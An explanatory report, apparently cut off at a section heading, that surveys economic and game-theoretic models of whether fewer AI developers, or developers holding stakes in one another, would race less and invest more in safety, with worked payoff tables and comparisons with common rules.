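# Can concentrating investment in selected AI developers reduce competitive pressure?

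## What would it mean to concentrate investment in selected AI developers?

Concentrating investment in selected artificial intelligence (AI) developers would mean steering money, computing power and talent toward a few of them. A developer, or lab, is an organisation that trains AI models, and a frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains the most capable ones. These companies compete for customers, researchers, computer chips and capital, and many people inside them say the competition pushes them to move faster than is safe. Concentrating investment is one suggested way to make AI development less hurried, either by reducing the number of rivals or by putting one developer far enough ahead that it could slow down.

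In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), published in September, senior AI executives and researchers describe a race that they cannot safely slow on their own. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had just written that no lab understood how to align and monitor its systems well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), from July, Leo Gao of OpenAI said that survival depended on coordinating to slow down. Such statements are easy to make, and the New York legislator Alex Bores replied that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by an international group of experts, also states that a firm that delays a release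 for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one.

Competitive pressure here means the extra speed or reduced care that a developer chooses because it has rivals. If a developer would be just as hasty without rivals, its haste has some other cause, and removing the rivals would not make it more careful.

### How two developers can both end up rushing

A small example with made-up numbers shows how the pressure works. Two developers are trying to build the same powerful system, and the first to succeed wins a prize worth 100. If the work ends in disaster, nobody gets anything. Each developer can either rush or be careful.

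If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning and the risk of disaster is 10%, so each expects 45 on average (half of 100, times the 90% chance of avoiding disaster). If only one rushes, it wins 80% of the time, but the risk of disaster rises to 30%, so it expects 56 and its careful rival expects 14. If both rush, each again has an even chance of winning, but the risk of disaster is 50%, so each expects 25.

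| One developer's expected winnings | Its rival is careful | Its rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 45 | 14 |
| It rushes | 56 | 25 |

Against a careful rival, a developer earns 56 by rushing and 45 by being careful. Against a rival that rushes, it earns 25 by rushing and 14 by being careful. Each developer can see that it does better by rushing whatever its rival does, so both rush. Each then earns 25 instead of the 45 it would have earned if both had been careful, and the chance of disaster is five times as high. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing only its own. It is also an example of the prisoner's dilemma mentioned in the July headline, because each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

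In the table, the first developer's decision to rush has two effects. It raises the risk of disaster from 10% to 30%, which alone would cut the developer's expected winnings from 45 to 35. It also raises the developer's chance of winning from 50% to 80%, which lifts its expected winnings from 35 to 56. The developer gains 11 overall, while its rival, which changed nothing, loses 31.

A developer gains from rushing because its chance of the prize depends on its performance relative to the other's. But a disaster harms both developers, whichever of them causes it, so the one that rushes bears only half of the risk it adds. The economist Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) builds a much fuller model on the same two parts, in which each lab gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the hazard that its speed adds. Gan's benchmark is a common rule, a limit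 on speed that binds every lab equally. In the small example, a rule against rushing would give both developers their 45 without changing the number of competitors.

The example assumes that haste is dangerous. The reason usually given is the safety-performance tradeoff, in which resources a developer uses to make a system safe are not available for making it more capable, and vice versa. For Gan, the scarce resource is computing power. A lab can use its chips to serve customers, train stronger models or do safety research, and a chip in use for one of these is unavailable for the others.

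The logic of this example is sound, but the result depends on the invented payoffs. If a single rushing developer raised the risk to 45% instead of 30%, its expected payoff would be 44, one point less than if it had been careful. A developer would then be careful if it expected its rival to be careful, but would still rush if it expected its rival to rush. This creates two equilibria, one safe and one dangerous, and the outcome depends on what each developer believes about the other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed from moment to moment, and also finds that both racing and holding back can be equilibria at intermediate levels of risk. If the risk were higher still, at 50% with one developer rushing and 90% with two, care would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

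Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about risk, argued in a 2023 essay for Time that an AI race differs from an arms race, which somebody can at least win, because the winner may be the AI. Grace compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by stepping carefully, but one person may decide to sprint despite the risk of breaking the ice, reasoning that Bob might sprint anyway and would be less careful. Whether rushing is worthwhile depends on how much safety a slower pace adds, how far one party's precautions protect the others, and whether coming second is a small loss or a catastrophe. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI. Developers who believe the first table describes their situation will act accordingly, even if they are wrong.

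### Racing and the cost of responsible development

The argument that racing lowers spending on safety predates current AI systems. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield made it in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when all three worked at OpenAI. Responsible development, as they describe it, includes testing a system's safety and security, studying its likely effects on society, and being willing to delay or abandon it. These steps take time and money, and developers lose the most by taking them when being first is very valuable.

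A company that is certain to be first will invest in safety up to the point that customers, courts and regulators make worthwhile. Suppose instead that it has rivals, and that every company prefers first place to second and second to third. If one company moves money from testing to speed, its expected rank improves and the others' ranks fall, which gives each of them a reason to make the same cut. Once they all have, the order is much the same as before, but every system is riskier. In principle, companies can keep cutting until winning is barely worthwhile.

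Not every industry that rewards speed ends up in a race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues argue that drug companies, for instance, avoid one because regulation, liability and market forces make established firms bear more of the cost of their failures, which raises the minimum level of safety. They also concede that their argument holds only if being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and in many markets they do better. A more recent theoretical paper, *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), supports this caution. It finds that first-mover advantages can lead to premature deployment, but that competition may also lead firms to delay so they can learn from experiments a rival has paid for.

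Askell and colleagues wanted companies to cooperate on safety while still competing on research, and did not propose reducing the number of developers. They thought cooperation was more likely where companies trust one another, share the gains from cooperating and lose little if a partner cheats. Seven years later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that evidence on how well these work over time is limited. Concentrating investment is instead an attempt to change who competes and what they stand to gain.

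### Three things that "concentration" can mean

Concentration means that fewer developers hold a larger share of the money, computing power or talent. People who recommend it may mean any of three changes, and the two-developer example shows that these are not equivalent.

Concentrating investment could mean having fewer developers. If the two in the example merge, the remaining company expects 90 from being careful and 70 from rushing. It has no competitor to beat, so it gains nothing by rushing. The effect is this clear because the merger ends the competition, whereas going from five developers to four would not. A sole developer also has less to fear from its customers. Askell and colleagues remark that a company able to keep all later competitors out would probably have weaker market incentives to develop responsibly, though it would still have some.

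Another way to concentrate investment is to keep the rivals but give one of them a larger lead, meaning a wider gap in capability or time between it and the next. Suppose that the leader wins 90% of the time when both are careful, and that rushing alone would raise this only to 95%. It expects 81 if it is careful and about 67 if it rushes, so it has no reason to rush. The laggard, the developer that is behind but still competing, expects 9 if it is careful. If rushing raises its chance of winning from 10% to 30%, it expects 21 from rushing. The leader still does best by staying careful, so the example settles with a careful leader, a rushing laggard and a 30% risk of disaster. That risk is lower than the 50% in the even race but well above the 10% when both are careful.

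Askell and colleagues note in a footnote that the wider the gap, the less reason the front-runner has to trade safety for speed. There is also some experimental evidence that falling behind has the opposite effect. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which they could choose a safe or an unsafe option, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe one. The participants were volunteers in a game, without the billions that company boards have at stake, but they responded to the same incentive as in the arithmetic.

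Alternatively, each developer can acquire a stake in the other's success, without any change in the number of developers or how closely matched they are. If the same investors owned both developers in equal shares, they would collect 90 if both were careful, 70 if one rushed and 50 if both rushed, so they would want both to be careful. A partial stake can also be enough. In the example, once each developer is entitled to a little more than a quarter of the other's winnings, being careful is the better choice whatever the other does. Shared ownership weakens the motive to beat a rival, but only if the owners' interests influence the people who decide how fast to go.

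The best-known informal case for concentration, *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* by the research group AI Impacts, mixes these changes. The piece, which is undated but cites Grace's 2023 essay, argues that it would be better for AI companies to merge or cooperate with their competitors. A single company with a clear lead could move cautiously if it cared about safety, whereas several leading companies might cut corners to get ahead of one another. AI Impacts is not sure that the incentives amount to a race, but it adds that believing in one may be enough to speed up development, and that companies with few or no competitors would be less likely to believe it. However, a merger guarantees only an absence of competitors, not a clear lead or a company that cares about safety.

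AI Impacts favours horizontal integration, which joins companies that do the same thing, but not vertical integration, which joins companies at different stages of production. It imagines an industry with a single company at each of five stages: making chips, maintaining operating systems, collecting training data, training base models and fine-tuning them for use. Any of the five could become alarmed and make further progress harder, and the others would have no competing supplier to turn to. If one company owned all five stages, there would be no race either, but everything would depend on that company's judgement. American competition law tends to be more tolerant of vertical mergers than of horizontal ones, because it is based on the assumption that faster progress and lower prices are good. AI Impacts reverses this preference when a technology might threaten human survival.

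The five-stage industry is a thought experiment, and AI Impacts doubts that any one of the companies could stop development completely. Each would also lose revenue by slowing down. Still, the argument adds a point missing from the two-developer table, which is that removing rivals also removes people who could have refused to proceed.

### What makes concentration market-based

Concentration is market-based when resources move through investment, prices, purchases, mergers by consent and people's choice of employer, rather than by order. For example, an investor might buy shares in one lab and decline to fund another, a cloud company might offer a favoured developer cheaper chips, or an engineer might change jobs. A government can take part as a customer or shareholder, but forbidding other developers to buy chips is not market-based.

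Any such scheme also needs a criterion for choosing which developer receives the resources. Investors already choose among developers, but they ordinarily do so by expected profit, and in a race the faster developer may well look more profitable than the careful one.

There seems to be no full published plan for concentrating investment in selected AI developers by market means alone, only separate models and suggestions. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman advised AI teams to merge, based on a mathematical race model. OpenAI planned for a voluntary form of concentration in 2018, when it promised to stop its competing work and assist any safety-conscious project that came closer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The promise would typically have taken effect when the project had a better-than-even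 chance of success within two years. Euronews (2026) reported that the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 did not include anything about stepping aside.

Other suggestions rely on the state. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the American and Chinese governments jointly back the world's best lab. Wioletta Dziuda, co-author of *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that policy might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and new capability.

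The closest thing to a worked-out design is one version of the scheme that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). In this version, people and governments worldwide, including rival powers, can buy shares in a single publicly traded company. The company gains a large lead and buys its competitors, while its foreign shareholders have slightly less reason to race against it. This version involves all three kinds of concentration. Bostrom takes no side between one such company and several, and he acknowledges that with several, one company's restraint may leave a gap for another to fill.

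The single-company version relies heavily on government help, including subsidies, tax breaks, rules that keep advanced chips from competitors, and an American promise not to enforce antitrust law. Bostrom expects the company to afford its acquisitions because official backing, along with official obstacles for its competitors, will let it raise capital cheaply. Without the government, the company would have to persuade investors to fund a buyout of the rest of the industry on the promise of future profits, and its rivals could make the same promise.

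## Is a race safer with fewer developers?

If a merger reduces five developers to four, those four are still racing and may not be any more careful. Whether they are depends on how much a developer gains by hurrying when it has three rivals instead of four, and on how much of the added danger falls on the developer itself. Several researchers have modelled this and reached different conclusions.

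Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman based their advice to merge on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), and later authors keep returning to that model. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute published the paper as a technical report, and it appeared in a journal in 2016.

### A race in which only the winner's safety counts

In the model, n developers compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability c between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). The developer with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first, so precautions slow a developer down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions don't affect this risk, because the race ends before they build anything.

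A developer values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the developer does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. µ sets how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a developer's score, which equals the whole spread of capability if µ is 1 but only a sixth of it if µ is 6.

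In the simplest version of the model, no developer knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this assumption is less odd than it sounds, since AI researchers know roughly what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. Because nothing distinguishes the developers, they all choose the same safety level, s, and each of the n developers has a 1/n chance of winning.

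Now let one developer lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, however many rivals it has. (With more rivals it is less likely to be in second place, but second place is likely to be closer to first, and the two effects cancel out.) Winning, instead of losing to an equally careful rival, is worth s − (1 − e)s, which is es. The developer therefore gains εes/µ. Against that, its AI is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster, but this matters only if it wins, so the cost is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

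es/µ = 1/n, and so s = µ/(en).

If µ/(en) is greater than 1, where n is the number of developers, every developer takes every precaution and there is no risk. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). With µ = 1 and e = 1, the chance is 50% with two developers and 80% with five.

In this version of the model, more rivals make the race more dangerous because each developer is less likely to win and therefore less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, not because the reward for cutting corners increases. The first mergers in a crowded field reduce the risk least. Going from five developers to four lowers it from 80% to 75%, while going from three to two lowers it from 67% to 50%. The merged developers in this comparison are no more capable than before, so any benefit from pooling their staff or chips would be additional.

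Enmity and the number of developers enter the formula only as a product. Halving enmity therefore has the same effect as halving the number of developers, and five developers with an enmity of 0.4 are as careful as two with an enmity of 1. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims. They also list merging into joint projects, which would reduce both enmity and the number of developers.

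### What developers know about each other

Suppose instead that every developer knows everyone's capability. The most capable one can be sure of winning, and it takes as many precautions as it can without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it. Let Δ be the gap in capability between them. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so its expected payoff from winning would be about s − Δ. Its expected payoff from letting the leader win is (1 − e)s. The two are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level of safety, or full safety if Δ is larger than e.

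The gap between the best and second-best developers tends to shrink as more developers join the race. With n developers it averages µ/(n + 1), a third of the range with two developers and a sixth with five. With µ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 67% with two developers and 83% with five. Both risks are higher than when nobody knew anything, which Armstrong and colleagues call surprising.

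The case in between produces an exception to the rule that fewer is safer. If each developer knows only its own capability, the able ones expect to win and take precautions, while the weak ones cut corners in the hope that everyone else is weaker still. A developer with capability x chooses safety x/k, up to a maximum of 1, where k = en − e + 1. The chance of disaster is then 1 − nµ/((n + 1)k) if µ is less than k, and (k/µ)ⁿ/(n + 1) if µ is k or more. The formulas for all three cases give these chances of disaster:

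| What each developer knows | Two developers (µ = 1, e = 1) | Five developers (µ = 1, e = 1) | Two developers (µ = 6, e = 0.5) | Five developers (µ = 6, e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 8.1% | 18.7% |

When µ is 6 and developers know only their own capability, a race with five developers is safer than a race with two. Each developer is more willing to cut corners in the larger race, doing so if its capability is below 3, compared with 1.5 in the smaller race. But the most capable developer wins, so the winner cuts corners only if every developer is below the threshold. This happens about 3% of the time with five developers and about 6% of the time with two. At the same level of enmity, the race with two developers is safer if µ is below about 3.8.

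The exception also disappears if the developers can see one another's capabilities, as the bottom row shows. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that splitting up teams would help only in very specific situations, and that someone would have to make sure the separated teams did not remember each other's capabilities. Frontier AI developers are between the two lower rows because they can test the models their rivals sell but not their rivals' unreleased models.

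The finding that knowledge is dangerous depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption for two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. In its model, a higher score raises the chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. The size of the increase depends on m, the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning if m is 5, and more than 99% if m is 50. Armstrong and colleagues' race is the limit in which m is infinite.

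When rivals learn each other's capabilities, they may discover that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect is larger only in highly decisive races. In their worked example, with µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, full knowledge is the most dangerous condition when decisiveness (m) is above 6. Below that, rivals are safer knowing about each other than knowing only about themselves. The researchers expect decisiveness to be low when builders must search widely for an approach that works, and high when a technology is an iteration of an existing one. By that test, scaling up a familiar kind of AI model is closer to the high-decisiveness case, where full knowledge is more dangerous.

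Their historical cases illustrate the argument but are too few to test it. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed that the United States was far behind. By the time the United States learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles, it had built 40. It went on to build more than 1,000. Better information might have prevented that race.

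Another reason to doubt that secrecy is safe is that developers can react to one another. In both of these models, developers choose their level of safety once, but the two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can keep adjusting their speed. If the danger is great enough, the leader advances to a chosen distance ahead of safety research and then waits, and firms that are level may pause together. This restraint is harder to sustain the longer progress stays hidden, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This does not settle whether restraint would survive a third firm.

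### When anyone's carelessness can cause the disaster

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a developer that is unlikely to win can be careless with little risk of harm, because its system will probably never exist. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider the case where losers' systems can also do harm, so the loser's precautions count towards overall safety. They find that both sides then take fewer precautions. In a race that is already risky, with total enmity and neither side aware of its own capability, each side is half as careful when both sides' precautions count equally as when only the winner's count. This is because each side alone loses performance by taking precautions, while its rival gets some of the benefit.

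That result is for two competitors. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, allows any number and finds that a race is safest with one developer and most dangerous with two. Each competitor after the second makes the race safer, so in this model, reducing the number of developers increases the danger unless only one remains.

In Polborn's model, each developer decides how loosely to restrict its technology, and looser restrictions make the technology stronger. Restrictions looser than some unknown threshold destroy everyone, so the risk depends only on the developer with the loosest restrictions. Polborn's historical example is the wartime fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. If a bomb of a certain size would ignite it, a second country building the same bomb would not add to the danger created by the first.

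Loosening the restrictions slightly is most likely to change who wins when a developer has only one rival. With N equal developers, the gain in the chance of winning is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 with two developers, 0.16 with five and 0.09 with ten. A developer's loss from a catastrophe hardly depends on the number of developers because, as Polborn puts it, "dead is dead" however many others die too. In one example, the developer that most wants to win values victory at a tenth of its loss from a catastrophe. If the chance of winning responds moderately to looser restrictions, the risk of catastrophe is about 7% with two developers and under 5% with five.

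Polborn's result requires that no developer values winning more than it values avoiding the catastrophe, which he regards as a mild condition. The result also compares the safest equilibrium possible with each number of developers. Total recklessness by every developer is always an equilibrium too, because one developer's restraint is useless if another shows none. The safest equilibrium depends only on the developer that most wants to win, so buying up the cautious developers would not make the race safer if that one remained. An additional competitor makes the race safer only if it is no keener to win than those already in it.

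In Armstrong and colleagues' simplest case, adding developers leaves the gain from haste unchanged but reduces the expected loss from it. In Polborn's model, adding developers reduces the gain but leaves most of the expected loss. The results differ because the models rest on different assumptions about how AI would go wrong. If all advanced systems share one hidden danger, and the first developer to go too far triggers it for everyone, Polborn's model is the better guide, and a merger that reduces three developers to two is a mistake. If developers' systems might fail for separate reasons, more developers mean more chances of failure.

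Gan considers two versions of that second possibility. In the first version, each lab adds a fixed hazard. As the number of labs grows, each may devote a smaller share of its computing power to capability research, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. In the second version, the industry's total hazard at a given research share does not depend on the number of labs, and each lab races harder when there are more of them. Fewer labs are safer in both versions, though in the first, each remaining lab may become less careful after rivals leave.

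### Racing for something with negative expected value

Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Polborn model a race to AGI in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, the race is safer with fewer firms.

The analysis holds the industry's total money and chips fixed while increasing the number of firms that share them. Each firm then puts a larger part of its share into speed. The industry as a whole moves faster and spends less on safety, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives. Concentrating the same resources in fewer firms would have the opposite effect.

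The model also has a critical market size, below which a firm expects to benefit from achieving AGI. In larger markets, achieving AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that does so, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had raced, so it might as well race and hope to win.

A made-up example shows how this can be rational. Suppose that success is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others, that a catastrophe costs every firm 200, and that AGI has a 40% chance of being catastrophic whoever builds it. The winner's expected value is 60% of 100 minus 40% of 200, or −20. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, which would leave them all at zero. But a firm that stands by while a rival builds it expects −80, so if somebody is going to build it, each firm would rather be the one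 that does. With these payoffs, the winner's expected value is negative when the risk is above one third. If each additional firm raises the risk, some number of firms will push it past that level.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also describes rivals who race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off. The model has two players, but the paper argues that the main result holds for more. This would explain why the heads of AI companies warn of disaster while spending billions to go faster. They may sincerely want everyone to stop but be unwilling to stop alone. Bueno de Mesquita added that companies may support regulation for a similar reason, because a rule for the whole industry reduces the pressure on each of them to neglect safety. Their calls for such rules are therefore weak evidence of public spirit, but may still be sincere.

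The critical size also determines whether giving every firm more resources makes AGI safer or more dangerous. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. In a market below the critical size, they also make AGI less likely to be catastrophic, because firms can do more safety work alongside their work on capability. Above the critical size, they make catastrophe more likely. Restricting access to computing power, which many people propose as a safety measure, could therefore increase the risk of catastrophe in an industry with few firms.

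This is why Dziuda suggests first limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Funding firms while the field is still crowded adds to the danger, but the same funding may reduce it after some firms have left. An investor who backs a favourite without causing any other firm to leave has taken only the second step. Even in the right order, the policy involves a compromise, because the support that makes AGI safer also brings it closer and leaves less time for anything outside the firms, such as legislation, to catch up. Following the advice also requires knowing whether the real industry is above or below the critical size.

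Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also argue that adding a public project that put safety ahead of speed could, in some environments, improve the outcome, both by offering a safer route to AGI and by encouraging private firms to be more careful. A private firm could have a similar influence if it convincingly committed to going slowly, because its competitors should respond by slowing down too. The outcome in this model therefore depends on how developers behave as well as how many there are, and adding a cautious developer may do more good than removing a hasty one. Promises of caution are hard to make credible, however, because a project that makes one has the same reason as any other to speed up when it falls behind.

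### One prize and no newcomers

Armstrong and colleagues assume a single prize for arriving first, as do Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. AI developers today compete in a market where several of them sell similar products, and a company that comes second with one model can come first with the next. Losing may therefore be less frightening than in these papers, but the race can still do harm. Polborn notes that the prize in his model can also be a benefit that the developers share unequally. In that case, the more steeply the shares favour the strongest, the more reckless the developers become.

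The fixed number of developers is a more serious limitation for anyone considering paying for mergers. Both models compare a race among many developers with a race among few, but neither includes new developers that enter because the survivors have become more profitable, or because engineers who disliked a merger have left to found their own company. In Armstrong and colleagues' simplest case, merging five developers into two lowers the risk of disaster from 80% to 50%. One newcomer raises it to 67%, and three bring it back to 80%. The investor who paid for the mergers would then have to buy the newcomers too, which would give others a reason to start more companies.

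## How much slower would a race between fewer developers be?

Buying out a competitor is expensive, so it matters how much time the purchase would gain. Most of the models described so far do not include calendar time, but Gan's does. In its main scenario, three racing developers get through the most dangerous stretch of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Two developers take 27.7 months, with a 53% chance. Three developers under a common rule take 69 months, with a 6% chance. Gan chose the inputs to illustrate a scenario and did not estimate them from data, so the figures can help compare policies but are not forecasts.

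### What each developer chooses

Gan's takeoff period starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer devotes a fixed 5% of its computing power to safety research, chooses a share for capability research once for the whole period, and uses the rest to serve customers.

A developer that devotes a larger share of its computing power to research finishes sooner, but the gain is limited because quadrupling research computing power only doubles the pace of progress. Total computing power also doubles every six months, so a slower developer has many more chips by the time it reaches the later stages than a faster one did. Cutting the research share from 50% to 25% delays the finish by only about four months.

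Using a powerful system is dangerous, and so is training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both dangers at every later stage, and a year of it cuts them by almost two thirds. Delay gives this knowledge time to accumulate but also prolongs exposure to existing systems. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only add exposure, and developers would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

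In the model, a catastrophe at any developer wipes out all of them. If there is no catastrophe, every developer keeps a business worth B and one also wins a commercial prize worth Π. Each month that a developer arrives ahead of a rival multiplies its odds of winning against that rival by e^κ, so κ measures how much arriving early helps. When κ is 0.075, a developer that arrives a year before two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one third if all three arrive together.

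### The price of a month's delay

To compare a race with a common rule, Gan asks how much safety a month of delay must bring before anyone will accept it. Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, H, which is added up over the whole takeoff period and corresponds to a 1 − e^(−H) chance of catastrophe. The value of a month, V, is how much one more month of delay lowers H, so a V of 1% means H falls by 0.01. In the main scenario, V rises with the research share, so developers that demand a higher V before they will slow down go faster.

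Suppose N developers are tied, and one of them considers finishing a month earlier by doing more research. Its system accounts for 1/N of the industry's hazard, so finishing earlier adds V/N to the danger everyone faces. In return, it gets its winnings a month sooner, which is worth r, the monthly discount rate.

It also gains better odds of the prize. From an even start, a month's lead raises its chance of winning by κ(N − 1)/N² for each month gained. Multiplying this by the prize and dividing by everything the developer expects to receive, Π/N + B, gives a proportional gain of κ(N − 1)π/N. Here π is Π/(Π + NB), the prize's share of what the whole industry stands to gain. The developer stops speeding up when the cost equals the gain:

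V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N, and so V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Under a common rule, all the developers speed up or slow down together, so no developer's odds of winning the prize change. Whoever sets the rule counts all of the added hazard instead of 1/N of it. The condition is then V = r.

With three developers, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the racing condition is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month, compared with 0.25% under the common rule. A racing developer would therefore refuse a month's delay that lowered cumulative hazard by 0.08, while developers under the common rule would accept one that lowered it by 0.003.

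The common rule is best for the developers jointly, but not necessarily for society, because it leaves out what customers gain from AI and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

If N is 1, the racing condition also becomes V = r, so a sole developer would choose the pace of the common rule without anyone imposing it. The problem for a policy of mergers arises when two developers remain.

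### Two developers, three and more

| | Capability research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three developers, κ half as large | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Three developers, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
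| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Going from three developers to two delays the finish by almost ten months and lowers the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points. This benefit is large, but it is only about a third of what the common rule achieves with all three developers still racing. Removing a developer does slightly less than even a common rule that could delay the finish by no more than a year. It also does less than a market in which the prize depended half as strongly on finishing first, perhaps because customers could easily switch to a later model.

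Going from five developers to four changes nothing, because in both cases every developer has reached the 95% ceiling and leaves its customers no computing power. A real company could hardly do that, since it needs revenue to pay for its chips. Gan excludes revenue during the takeoff period from the developers' payoffs, which makes the figures for races with four or more developers less believable than those for two or three.

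Research would continue even at the common rule's research share of 0.06%, because computing power would grow nearly 3,000-fold over 69 months. By the end, 0.06% of a developer's chips would provide more computing power than all its chips did at the start. This assumes that somebody would keep paying for that growth through almost six years of slow progress.

If the prize still favoured speed but each developer counted all the hazard its own research adds, research would fall to 3.1% and the chance of catastrophe to 33%. The prize and the uncounted hazard reinforce each other, because a developer that counts only a third of the hazard gives any private gain from speed three times as much weight relative to the hazard.

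### Where the third developer's chips go

In Gan's comparison, each developer has the same computing power regardless of how many developers there are, so removing the third developer also removes its chips. Concentrating investment instead passes those chips to the remaining developers.

In Gan's equations, increasing a developer's chips by 50% has the same effect on its progress as increasing its research share by 50%. If the two survivors split the third developer's chips and kept their research shares at 11%, their takeoff period would last about 25 months instead of 27.7. They could instead reduce their research shares, do the same amount of research as before and use the extra chips to serve customers. The equations imply that they would do this, because in the model they limit their research out of fear of catastrophe and already have chips to spare.

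Real developers say they are short of chips, and they would probably put some of the new ones into research. More chips might also speed up safety research, which the model does not include. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model is closer to a merger because it has a fixed pool of resources, but it has no dates.

### If every developer adds its own danger

The figures above come from the version of Gan's model in which the number of developers does not affect the industry's total hazard at a given research share. This isolates the effect of competition on incentives, but it oddly makes each developer's system less dangerous as others join. In the alternative version, each developer's hazard at a given research share is a third of the three-developer total, however many developers there are.

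The racing condition becomes V = 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)π. With the same prize and business value as before, the required V is 7.5% a month for two developers, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Each developer is therefore as hasty in a race of five as in a race of two, and less hasty than in a race of three. Adding a rival still makes it harder for each developer to win, but no longer reduces the share of its own hazard that each developer takes into account. Polborn found that, for much the same reason, developers become more careful as their number grows beyond two.

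Five developers are still more dangerous than two because they have two and a half times as many systems that could fail. An investor who reduced five developers to three would make each remaining developer hastier but still lower the overall risk. Gan's calculations cover no more than five developers and do not prove that total risk always rises with the number of developers.

### Slowing down without removing anyone

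If one of the three developers slowed down alone, cutting its research share to the common rule's 0.06%, the other two would reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%. This is about 27% of the reduction that the common rule would bring. It is also nearly as large as the reduction if that developer left the industry altogether, at least if total hazard does not depend on the number of developers.

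Whether rivals slow down when one developer does depends on the size of the prize and the number of developers, N. If one developer in a level race slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if Π/B, the prize relative to the value of the business, is greater than N(N − 2), and speed up if it is smaller. With four developers, the prize must be worth more than eight times the business. With three, it must be worth more than three times the business, and with two, any prize is enough. Having fewer developers would thus make rivals more likely to slow down when one does, a benefit of concentration that the table does not include. In the main scenario, the prize is worth exactly three times the business, which is the threshold for three developers, so rivals respond only to larger cuts.

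Each of the three developers would still gain by breaking a promise to hold itself to the common rule's pace, so Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge would not last.

Publishing research would have a stronger effect. If every developer published all its capability findings at once, none could get ahead of the others, so speed would no longer improve anyone's odds of winning the prize. Each developer's research would also advance every other developer's system, so each developer would have to consider all the hazard its work added. In this ideal case, the developers would choose the same slow pace as under the common rule, however many of them there were.

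Actual publication falls well short of this. A delay of a few months gives the publisher a head start, companies keep their most valuable research private, and foreign competitors, which Gan's model leaves out, can read whatever is published. Publishing everything would also give away the advantage that investors pay for.

### How much depends on the starting assumptions

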